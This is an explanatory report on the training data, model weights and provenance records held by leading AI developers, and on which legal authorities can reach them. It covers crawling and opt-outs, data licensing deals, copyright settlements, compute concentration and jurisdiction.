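# Who controls AI training data, model weights and their provenance, and which legal authorities can reach them

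## What training data, weights and provenance are

Training data is the text, images, code, recordings and human feedback from which an AI model learns. Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model does. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Provenance is the record of where the data or the weights came from. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, hold the largest collections of data, the most capable weights and most of the provenance records. Regulators, courts, authors and rival companies often want to see those records, and many are in a different country from the company that holds them.

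The records are easiest to understand by following one model from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra is a convenient example because OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, put it on the European market on 3 September 2026, and EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. For records OpenAI hasn't published, more open projects provide examples.

### From collection to paid access

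OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives quantities only as broad ranges. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the highest ranges on the official form, so the true amounts could be far larger.

Much of this material comes from crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. OpenAI runs one, GPTBot, and also uses Common Crawl, a public archive of pages that a separate organisation has crawled. OpenAI says it designed GPTBot to obey robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner states which crawlers may copy which pages. A crawl log records which addresses the crawler visited, when, and what each site's robots.txt file contained that day. OpenAI has not published the crawl log for Astra. Its summary describes the crawled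 sites by category, names no domains, and dates the collection from "approximately March 2013" to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either someone else collected the oldest pages or the date refers to something other than OpenAI's own crawling, and finding out which would require the log.

Developers also obtain data under contract, with licences and purchase agreements as the records. On the official form, developers state whether they have commercial licensing deals with rightsholders. OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to unpublished archives. It also obtained private datasets from third parties it does not name. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, gives the answer "yes" and adds that some of the data came from physical texts the company had acquired.

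The company's own users are another source of training data. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, subject to each user's privacy settings, so the relevant record is what that user had agreed to at the time. Human feedback comes from people who are paid to produce it. OpenAI and its vendors hired experienced professionals to create examples of office work. Anthropic's system card (a long safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers, engaged through data-work platforms, whose tasks include choosing the responses they prefer. Companies also train on synthetic data, which other models generate. OpenAI says the models it used for this include GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models that it doesn't name, some of them from third parties.

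Before training, developers remove duplicates, low-quality pages and illegal material from the data they collect. They find some of the illegal material by hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The provenance record for this step is a dataset list that gives the version, licence and filtering of every source. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) publish such a list in *Apertus 1.5* for a family of models from Swiss public institutions. They freeze the list before each stage of training, because a later change would make the software repeat or skip documents without warning.

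Xu and colleagues also show how much the choice of filtering rule can affect the amount of data removed. For MINT-1T, a public collection of web pages with images, they considered keeping only domains that appear in an existing database of robots.txt files, which would have discarded roughly 96% of the collection. The rule they use for text, which drops only the domains on an exclusion list, removes about 2%. Some image datasets keep only the address of the server that hosts the picture, not the page on which it appeared. If the first collector discards the page address, later users cannot check it, so Xu and colleagues could not apply site owners' opt-outs to these datasets and recorded the gap.

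Training runs in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the stages used by Ai2, an American research institute. Ai2 started with a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens and selected 5.9 trillion for pretraining, the main run, in which a model learns to predict the next token and the software adjusts the weights after each batch of text. The model then trained on a further 100 billion tokens of harder mathematics, science and code, followed by about 50 billion tokens of long documents. Finally, in post-training, it imitated good answers, learned from pairs of better and worse ones, and practised on tasks whose results a program can check.

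A run like this produces a training log, which records the settings, the order of the data and the model's error over time, and checkpoints, which are intermediate copies of the weights. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of research models trained on Ai2's corpus, may have the fullest public set. It consists of 386 saved training states, the exact data order and an index of documents, so anyone can regenerate the data behind any training step. Closed developers also save checkpoints. Anthropic says it tested several "snapshots" of Mythos 5.1, but it does not release them.

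Training produces the final weights. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion of them, and at two bytes each they take up about 64 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. OpenAI's customers never receive the equivalent file for Astra. They send text or images to OpenAI's model and get text back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Customers can also use the model through ChatGPT subscriptions and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement. Paid access creates usage logs as well. According to a third-party tracker page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI by default keeps for 30 days the logs it uses to spot abuse by business customers.

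### Why data and weights behave differently

Training data and weights are both files, and they cost almost nothing to copy. At roughly four bytes of text per token, Olmo 3's full pretraining mix is about 24 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) lists the properties that make data hard for a government to control: using it doesn't use it up, it is difficult to keep people away from it once it is online, it copies without loss, and it is easy to hide because it doesn't need the large buildings and specialised chips that give away a big training run. Most of this applies equally to weights after they leak.

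A training collection has many outside owners and suppliers, and each is a possible claimant, whatever country they are in. Hausenloy and colleagues list people who post on social media, journalists, researchers, picture agencies such as Getty Images and specialist vendors such as Scale AI. An author may hold copyright in one document, a person named in it may have privacy rights, and a vendor has a contract. Each may still have the original, but none can see the whole collection.

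Usually only the developer holds a model's weights. Outsiders then have no copy to compare and no contract to invoke, and the developer protects the file mainly by keeping it secret. Anthropic, for example, lists security controls against weight theft among its safeguards. Even someone who has the file can learn little from it about the training data, because no single number in it corresponds to a page or a book. Statistical tests can recover some traces of the data, but they are a poor substitute for records of what was used.

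Synthetic data blurs this contrast. A developer that generates its own training text has no outside supplier for that part of its data, and Hausenloy and colleagues worry that it could generate the text without regulators knowing.

### Data provenance and model provenance

Data provenance is the record of where training data came from, on what terms the developer obtained it and what was done to it. Model provenance is the record of how a set of weights was produced, including any earlier model it was built from. The first step in tracing the model provenance of Apertus 1.5 is simple, because its makers took the weights of Apertus 1.0 and continued training them.

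A model's provenance is usually complicated. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, a tool that reads a released model's reports, code and dataset pages, identifies every other model or dataset that contributed to it, and then repeats the process for each of those. The paper calls a dependency direct if it affected the new model's training or weights, for example by writing some of the data, filtering it or converting scanned pages into text. A dependency is indirect if it only influenced the developers' decisions, for example by scoring trial versions. The paper reports 1,060 confirmed dependencies across four well-documented releases, in chains up to eight steps long. One chain ran from SmolLM3, a small open model, through a mathematics dataset to a classifier trained with the help of Meta's Llama, whose licence has its own conditions.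 The developers themselves had not known about some of the links.

These counts are minimums, because the tool finds only what somebody wrote down. A secretive developer will therefore appear to have built on fewer models than an open one. Inspecting the weights does not fix this. Adhikesaven and colleagues note that filtering, rewriting and judging by other models leave little or no trace in them.

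Which models count as Astra's dependencies varies with the definition. Under "model dependencies", OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model, but a few pages later it names three earlier GPT models whose outputs went into the training data. Both statements can be true, because the first is about the weights from which training started. Under the broader definition, which includes models whose outputs were used for training, Astra has at least three direct dependencies that OpenAI has disclosed.

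A model can have open weights without open data. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and sells access. Neither term indicates whether the training data is public. Xu and colleagues observe that even the strongest openly released models typically come without their data or training code. People in the field reserve "fully open" for releases that include both. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an article announcing that model, reports that the weights came with full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and a technical report. Fully open models are rare, and Xu and colleagues concede that these models still trail open-weight models in ability. Outsiders therefore mostly can't check the provenance of the models that people most want to check.

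### The three powers in "jurisdiction"

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for three different powers. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, separates them in its *Restatement* of US foreign relations law, an influential summary that has gone through several versions. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, sets out the definitions in the fourth:

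- Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for people, property or conduct.
- Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to apply the law to people or things, chiefly through courts and tribunals.
- Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel people to comply.

The power to make rules reaches furthest. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect at home. The fourth version requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates. Ryngaert criticizes the drafters for not defining how strong the connection must be, and asks whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account is enough. One could ask the same about a developer whose only link with a country is that people there can open the developer's website.

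Enforcement is much narrower. Officials of one state may not search a building or seize a server in another without that state's consent. Suppose country A passes a law requiring developers to hand over their crawl logs if A's residents use their chatbots, and a company with all its staff, servers and money in country B refuses. Because the chatbot affects people in A, A can reasonably claim the power to make the rule, and its courts may well hear the case and impose a fine. But A's inspectors cannot enter the company's data centre in B, and B's courts will probably decline to collect a foreign regulator's penalty. A can still block the chatbot at home or seize any property the company has there.

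Two states may also have good claims over the same company. Ryngaert agrees with the fourth version that customary international law does not oblige a state to weigh its interests against the other state's in each case. He argues that broader principles, such as non-intervention and proportionality, still set some limit.

### The developers and where they are

*Leading AI companies*, a tracking page by the research group Epoch AI, attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". The table lists the best-known developers and the usual status of their main models.

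| Developer | Home country | Main models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Closed |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini | Closed |
| Meta | United States | Llama | Open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Mostly open |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Open |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Open |
| Z.ai | China | GLM | Open |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral | Mostly open |

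A company's home country is where it has its headquarters, but its data centres, stored data and users are often elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, has its headquarters in San Francisco. It trained Astra at its Stargate site in Texas, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports. Customers can choose to keep their data in any of ten places, including the EU, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, according to the tracker page *GPT-6 Astra*. Under EU law, the model's provider is OpenAI Ireland Ltd, a subsidiary in Dublin. Anthropic also has a Dublin subsidiary in this role. Neither company discloses in its training summary where it keeps its crawl logs or weights.

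## Why a few developers hold the most training data

A few companies hold the most training data partly because site owners let some crawlers read their public pages and turn others away. The other reasons are mostly money and customers. Large developers can pay for licences and expert work, learn from their own users, and settle copyright claims that would bankrupt a smaller company. An entrant with enough investment could buy some of these advantages, but not Google's position in search.

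### Crawling

Site owners let Google's crawler, Googlebot, copy their pages because they need visitors from Google's search engine. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Consultation* (2026) reports that, in figures from 13 news and press publishers, Google supplied 37% of online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. Googlebot also collects material for Google's AI products, so a publisher that blocks it to avoid AI training also disappears from Google's search results.

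Data from Cloudflare (2026) give an idea of how valuable this access is. The company, which handles traffic for millions of websites, counted the distinct web addresses that each crawler visited between 1 December 2025 and 31 January 2026. Googlebot reached about 1.7 times as many as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 1.76 times as many as OpenAI's GPTBot, 3 times as many as Meta's crawler and 5 times as many as Amazon's. It reached 167 times as many as the crawler of Perplexity, a smaller AI search company, and 714 times as many as Common Crawl's.

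Google's lead over its closest rivals is therefore less than twofold. All of these companies are much further ahead of a developer that relies on Common Crawl. GPTBot, for example, reached about 400 times as many addresses as Common Crawl's bot, based on dividing one ratio by the other. This comparison covers only fresh pages, because the size of an archive built up over many years can't be reliably estimated from two months of crawling. A page that a bot visited also may not have gone into a training set.

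Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells tools for blocking crawlers. It submitted these figures to persuade the regulator to make Google split Googlebot into separate crawlers for search and AI, which Cloudflare's customers could then block separately. The figures cover only the traffic that Cloudflare can see. They also don't show whether a crawler reached fewer pages because site owners blocked it or because its operator couldn't afford to crawl more, although Cloudflare reports that almost no website blocks Googlebot completely.

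Google lets site owners opt out of AI training by adding a rule for Google-Extended to robots.txt. Google-Extended has no crawler of its own, so Googlebot still visits the site, but Google leaves the pages out of certain AI uses. In late 2024, Google defined those uses as its Gemini apps and the Gemini models it sells to developers through its cloud service, and promised that opting out would not affect a site's search ranking.

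The definition left a large gap. Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out* reports that Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, testified that the opt-out bound only DeepMind. He was speaking in May 2025 at a trial over remedies for Google's search monopoly. Google's search division could take the Gemini model and train it further, for use in search, on pages whose owners had opted out. According to a Google document from August 2024, removing opted-out material had cut one collection from 160 billion tokens to 80 billion. That collection is small next to the trillions of tokens in a full pretraining run, so opt-outs may not have removed half of all Google's training data. Still, the cut suggests that many publishers had opted out and that search could use their material.

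Google has since widened the opt-out. Site owners can use Google-Extended to limit the use of their content in training the models that write AI answers in search, according to *Search generative AI control*, a Google help page from mid-2026. The page also describes a new switch, then being tested on some sites, that keeps a site out of those answers but doesn't affect training. A publisher who wants to opt out of both training and AI answers has to set both controls.

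In the UK, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), dated 3 June, requires Google to let publishers withhold pages from AI answers in search and from model training, both for search and for products such as the Gemini assistant. Training includes fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a narrower job. The CMA's first proposal left out fine-tuning for search, and publishers objected that Google could fine-tune on their pages instead of consulting those pages when it composed an answer. Most of the requirement took effect at the start of December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to provide page-by-page control over AI answers.

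The limits matter as much as the coverage:

- Google need not remove pages that were in its models before the owner opted out.
- The duty applies to output that Google shows to users in the UK, although publishers in any country can use the controls.
- Google may not pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may take the same pages from an open dataset.

The UK limit seems hard to apply to training, because one model usually serves many countries. Google would have to leave the pages out everywhere or maintain a separate model for British users.

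Cloudflare's main objection is that publishers will still depend on Google to honour their choice. A publisher can see in its server logs whether a crawler came, but not what Google did with the page afterwards. This objection seems right, even though Cloudflare has a commercial interest in making it. Google complains that the rules could restrict it more than its AI rivals, which is also true, though its rivals don't own the search engine that publishers depend on.

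None of this gives an entrant more web pages, and an entrant may arrive too late to collect what older companies already have. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, observe that site owners' restrictions on crawling have turned much of the web from a free resource into one that owners can withhold. A developer that starts now has to ask those owners for permission, while one that copied a site before its owner objected may still have the copy.

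### Licences

Developers can pay for data that crawlers can't reach. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 deals from 2020 to 2025, which they found in company filings, announcements and press reports. The table shows some of them.

| Seller | Buyer | Material | Reported price | Do creators get a share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | News archive | Over $250 million for five years | No |
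| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year | No |
| New York Times | Amazon | News, recipes, sport | $20–25 million a year | No |
| Wiley | Anthropic, Amazon, Perplexity | Scientific texts | $23 million | No |
| Shutterstock | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Apple | Stock images and video | $25–30 million per deal | Partly |
| Freepik | AI companies | About 200 million images | About $6 million | No |
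| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title | Yes, half |
| Le Monde | OpenAI, Perplexity | News | Undisclosed | Yes, 25% to journalists |

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count 7 of the 24 deals as paying the people who made the material and the other 17 as paying only intermediary companies. The figure of 17 is probably too high. Their list marks several of those deals as "unclear" or "partial", and it includes a free public dataset and the purchase of a software company, where the question of paying creators hardly arises. The general pattern still looks sound. An individual writer has too little material to interest a large developer, so publishers and platforms gather the work of many people and keep the fee.

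The size of the payments is an obstacle for entrants, even though most of the licences are non-exclusive and the seller can sell the same archive again. Reddit's annual fee from Google, for one website, is about a seventh of the $435 million that Cohere, a Canadian developer, had raised in total by March 2024. There is also no standard contract, so the two sides negotiate each deal from scratch, and a seller that lets the buyer inspect the data first risks having it copied. A company with lawyers on staff and money for a few bad purchases copes with this better than a start-up does. Some sellers accept part of their fee in credits for the buyer's AI services, as News Corp did with OpenAI, and only a company with a service worth having can offer such credits.

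Large developers may have a further reason to pay for material they could lawfully use for free, because paying can make free copying legally riskier for smaller competitors. American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", and judges deciding whether a use is fair consider whether it damages the market for the original. Suppose a large developer thinks it would win such a case but pays News Corp $50 million a year anyway. Other publishers can now cite the deal as evidence of a market for training licences, and argue that a start-up which copies for free is taking sales from it. The large developer gets some legal safety for a sum it will barely notice, while the start-up can no longer count on free material and faces a licence price that its competitor helped set.

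How well this works depends on judges, and the early American rulings disagreed. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up that Thomson Reuters had sued. In June Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that authors had no right to such a market. Payment could also become normal without a ruling if investors and business customers start to insist on licensed data. The deals have simpler explanations too. A licence can give a developer unpublished archives and a reliable feed of new articles, and it can end a dispute. The reported terms do not show that developers pay to raise their rivals' costs.

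### Users and paid experts

A company with a popular product collects data that outsiders cannot crawl. The 2024 Google document discussed at the trial listed records of search sessions, along with YouTube videos, as data that could improve the company's models. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had wondered in a comment on another document how much a model would improve if Google trained it on search data, including rankings. Collins was not aware that anyone had built such a model, Bloomberg reports. The testimony therefore shows that Google has this advantage and has thought about it, but not how much Google has used it.

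OpenAI has a similar advantage in its users' ChatGPT conversations, which show what people ask for and where the model disappoints them. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 61.3% of the market for chatbot tools and Google's Gemini had 14.6%, according to figures quoted in Abbott and Marar's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*. A new developer has no such conversations to learn from until it has users, and it needs a good model to attract them.

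This sort of data helps whoever is already ahead, but it can't be essential for getting started, because OpenAI had neither a search engine nor a social network when it launched ChatGPT and still overtook companies that had both. Regulators can also slightly reduce the incumbent's control over the data. Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search* reports that in June 2026 the UK ordered Google to let people transfer their search data to authorised third parties, such as rewards platforms. An authorised developer would still have to persuade users one at a time, so it is unlikely to collect nearly as much data as Google has.

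Expert data is easier to obtain, but expensive. Developers commission doctors, lawyers, programmers and others to write problems, model answers and corrections, usually through a platform that charges an hourly rate plus its own fee. One platform, Mercor, had annualised revenue of $450 million in 2025, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. That is more than Cohere had raised in total by March 2024. An entrant can hire experts through the same platforms, but it usually can't buy the data they have already produced for another developer, because each customer commissions new work rather than licensing an archive that the platform could also license to others.

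A very rich company can also buy a stake in a data supplier. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which organises the labelling and checking of training data. After that, any rival that used Scale was sending its data requirements to a company nearly half-owned by Meta.

### The price of a lawsuit

A large developer can afford an expensive mistake in how it acquires training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Andrea Bartz and other authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put at about $3,000 a book, implying roughly 500,000 books.

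The sum could have been far larger. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful. For 500,000 books, that comes to between $375 million and $75 billion. A developer that goes to trial must be able to operate under that uncertainty for years.

Abbott and Marar give the total funding of several independent developers as of March 2024, which allows a rough comparison with the settlement.

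| Developer | Raised by March 2024 | Settlement as a share of that |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5 billion | 30% |
| Aleph Alpha | $641 million | 234% |
| Mistral AI | $553 million | 271% |
| Cohere | $435 million | 345% |
| AI21 Labs | $321 million | 467% |

These figures predate the settlement by eighteen months and, if anything, understate Anthropic's funding advantage, because it announced a further $13 billion in the month it settled. The payment was large, but Anthropic could afford it. The same payment would have taken more than three quarters of what the other four companies had raised between them. A start-up with fewer pirated books would owe less, because the total depends on the number of works, but even 100,000 books at $3,000 each would cost $300 million.

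The settlement cost Anthropic less than licences would have at HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title, which comes to $2.5 billion for 500,000 books. The comparison is rough, because a bulk buyer would expect a discount and the settlement required Anthropic to delete the pirated files, which a licence would not. Still, it suggests that a company that can afford to settle later has less reason to seek licences first.

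A cheaper lawful route is to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, which Alsup also accepted when Anthropic did it. An entrant could do the same under that ruling and avoid the piracy claim, though buying and scanning half a million books is a serious undertaking for a small company. The ruling does not determine whether such training is lawful outside the United States.

### Whether data is a barrier to entry

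Abbott and Marar, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, think that all this falls well short of a barrier to entry. They are responding to regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission, which worry that companies with large stores of private data could deny it to rivals and then raise prices. They say that every industry has start-up costs and that data is one of them. They argue that an entry cost should count as a barrier only if it delays or prevents entry and thereby leaves consumers worse off than a government remedy would. In their view, the cost of data doesn't meet that test if investors will fund a promising entrant.

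The evidence that new developers can enter the market is fairly strong. GPT-4 had a large technical lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 seventeen other laboratories had models that surpassed it. Today's best-known developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral AI, none of which owns a major search engine or social network. This suggests that private user data is not indispensable.

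Abbott and Marar are less consistently right about where entrants can find data. They begin with open collections, and they are right that a newcomer can get a long way with these. For example, anyone may reuse the text on which Ai2 trained Olmo 3. But fully open models still trail the best open-weight ones, which is a reason to doubt that open collections are a full substitute. Data may not be the main cause of this gap, since the institutes that make fully open models also have much less computing power.

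Abbott and Marar also point to a thriving market in data, whose owners have every incentive to sell to large and small companies alike. Most of the deals above are non-exclusive, which partly supports this, but they are private deals at prices a start-up would struggle to pay. Abbott and Marar add that anyone can scrape the public posts on which Meta trains. But Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for posts that are also public, even though it owns the most extensive crawler in Cloudflare's figures. Presumably scraping doesn't get Google the same thing, or not with the same legal safety.

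Synthetic data, their remaining source, reduces the need for human writing but doesn't eliminate it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas judge that it can't fully replace real data for rare cases and new subjects, and Abbott and Marar acknowledge research in which models deteriorated after training on AI output. Generating synthetic data also requires a good model. OpenAI can use its own, but an entrant has to use an open-weight model or pay for a closed one, and the leading closed developers' terms forbid customers from using the output to build a competitor.

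The two sides disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Abbott and Marar ask whether governments should intervene now to protect consumers, for example by forcing platforms to share data or banning certain mergers. They fear that such measures would discourage companies from building platforms, and they prefer to apply existing antitrust law when a company abuses its position. One can agree with that and still think that data is concentrated. Their argument also largely shifts the problem from data to money. If money buys data, the companies with the most money will have the most data and most of the records of where it came from. On the evidence so far, a well-funded newcomer can build a good model without an incumbent's private data, but a poorly funded one can do so only by accepting older, freer material and more legal risk.

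### Record-keeping as an advantage

Rules meant to open up these collections could make the concentration worse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, raised this objection in 2025 to AB 412, a California bill that would require developers to document the registered copyrighted works in their training data and answer owners who ask about them. The foundation argued that a two-person company would face the same duty as Google, and that nobody could reliably match trillions of words against US copyright registrations, which are hard to search by machine. It said large companies could hire staff to try or license everything, while small ones would have to give up.

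The objection is strongest for a start-up that trains on a web archive somebody else collected. Identifying the works in such an archive costs about the same whether the resulting model earns $10,000 or $10 billion, so the burden is heaviest, relative to income, on the smallest developer. The objection is weaker against provenance duties in general. Ai2 and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus publish detailed accounts of their data on far smaller budgets than OpenAI's. They list whole datasets, which a developer can do as it goes along. AB 412 concerns individual works and their legal status, which account for most of the cost that worries the foundation. A legislature could require every developer to list its datasets but only those above a certain size to document individual works, or it could pay for a registry that software can search.

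## Why a few developers hold the most capable weights

A developer with enough money can buy computing power even more directly than it can buy data. Copying a finished set of weights costs almost nothing, but training one takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the developer pays for them before it has anything to sell. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at about $5 million in 2020 and GPT-4 at $40 million to $100 million in 2023.

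Industries with high fixed costs and cheap copies tend to end up with few companies, because the company with the most customers can spread the fixed cost over more people. If a set of weights costs $500 million to train, that is 50 cents a user for a service with a billion users, roughly as many as OpenAI has, and $50 a user for a service with ten million.

Running the model costs money because every answer uses chips and electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and training. Paying customers cover at least part of the cost of serving users as it arises, but the developer cannot recover its research and training spending if the model doesn't sell.

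### Experiments cost more than the final run

OpenAI spent roughly $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. Its total spending on research computing was about ten times that, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest went to trial runs of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

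Epoch AI could check whether this was unique to OpenAI because two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Developer | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
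| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The shares are rough estimates. For the two Chinese companies, Epoch AI estimated how many calculations each published model needed, then converted that number to dollars by assuming a chip rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour and a range of efficiencies. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, might have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Even so, the final run would be the main expense only if experiments cost several times less than they appear to.

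Expensive experiments favour developers that are already ahead. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work in a full-sized model, so a developer has to test many and pay for the failures. OpenAI's research budget was about 35 times MiniMax's, which let it test more ideas or test them in much larger models. OpenAI also keeps what it learns from these tests, and rivals who read about its successes in a paper may seldom find out which other ideas failed.

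The same costs make it cheaper to follow than to lead. Once a rival learns that an idea works, from a publication, a rumour or a released model's behaviour, it can skip most of the tests and reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. High research costs are therefore better at protecting a lead of some months than a permanent one.

A follower that skips experiments should spend a larger share of its research budget on final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the three companies' accounts and found it at MiniMax, but MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its Hailuo video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

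### Computing power in December 2025

Epoch AI has also estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users combined. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, so a newer chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of models at once, each with as much computation as GPT-4's training took.

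Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that the quality of the evidence differs a lot between companies. The table gives the September 2026 estimates in millions of H100-equivalents, with the range that Epoch AI is 90% confident contains the true figure.

| Developer | Median | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figures for electrical power |
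| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's total and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Known data centres, reported spending, a rival's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's total and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Two large data centres in Memphis |

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its power capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into chips, using Nvidia's specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI had. Power tripled each year, but computing capacity roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more computing per watt. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill for 2025 by plausible rental prices and got a similar answer.

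It is hard to decide how much of Google's and Meta's computing power to count. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and the rest also runs services such as recommendation systems. Meta uses many of its chips to choose what appears in people's Instagram feeds. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

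The order may have changed since. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of the two Memphis data centres, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing that year, three times its 2025 budget.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide, which would give these developers 38% of the total. Their share would be about half if new chips take longer to install than Epoch assumed. A lot of AI computing capacity is therefore outside the leading labs. Much of it belongs to companies that rent it out, so a new developer's main difficulty is probably paying for chips rather than finding them.

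### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes most of the world's AI computing power to a few very large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some definitions, Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google.

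Training a model requires the data and weights to be on machines connected to the chips, so the cloud companies have their tenants' training data and unfinished weights in their buildings, even if contracts and encryption keep their staff from reading the files. They also hold finished weights, because they sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI receives a share of Microsoft's revenue from this service but has no operational control over the machines.

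An authority that wants a developer's files may therefore have two companies to approach, possibly in different countries. The arrangement also makes the leading developers less independent of one another than they appear. Google and SpaceXAI both compete with Anthropic and rent chips to it.

### Concentration by country

The economists Marty and Warin argue that researchers have paid too little attention to where this equipment is. They find that a few countries, as well as a few firms, have the capacity to set model weights, meaning the ability to train a leading model from scratch. They say location matters because a data centre can't move and is subject to local law. A country without one can use foreign models, but another government or a foreign company could cut off its access.

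A 2025 survey by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu found data centres with AI chips in only 33 countries, of which 24 could train a full-scale model. Of the 132 large sites in the survey, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. The EU is not the leader despite having more sites than the United States or China, so the number of sites is a poor measure of who can train the best models. The size of the sites and the money behind them matter more. The survey is better evidence about the 160 or so countries that have no data centres with AI chips.

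Even the countries with data centres depend on others for chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. This dependence gives US export controls their force.

Marty and Warin's list of the firms that could afford to train a leading model has proved less accurate than their argument about countries. In September 2025 they named OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, Meta and possibly Anthropic in the United States, and Baidu and Huawei in China. They left out Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which have since become some of the best-known Chinese developers. All four are still in one of the same two countries, which suggests that new firms can join the leaders more easily than new countries can.

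The omission of DeepSeek is odd, because Marty and Warin discuss it at length as the best counterexample to their own argument. They also call it "fictitious but plausible", though it is a real company. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, performed about as well as models that cost much more. Marty and Warin cite a reported training cost of about $6 million on 2,000 Nvidia chips, against $80 million to $100 million and 16,000 chips for comparable models.

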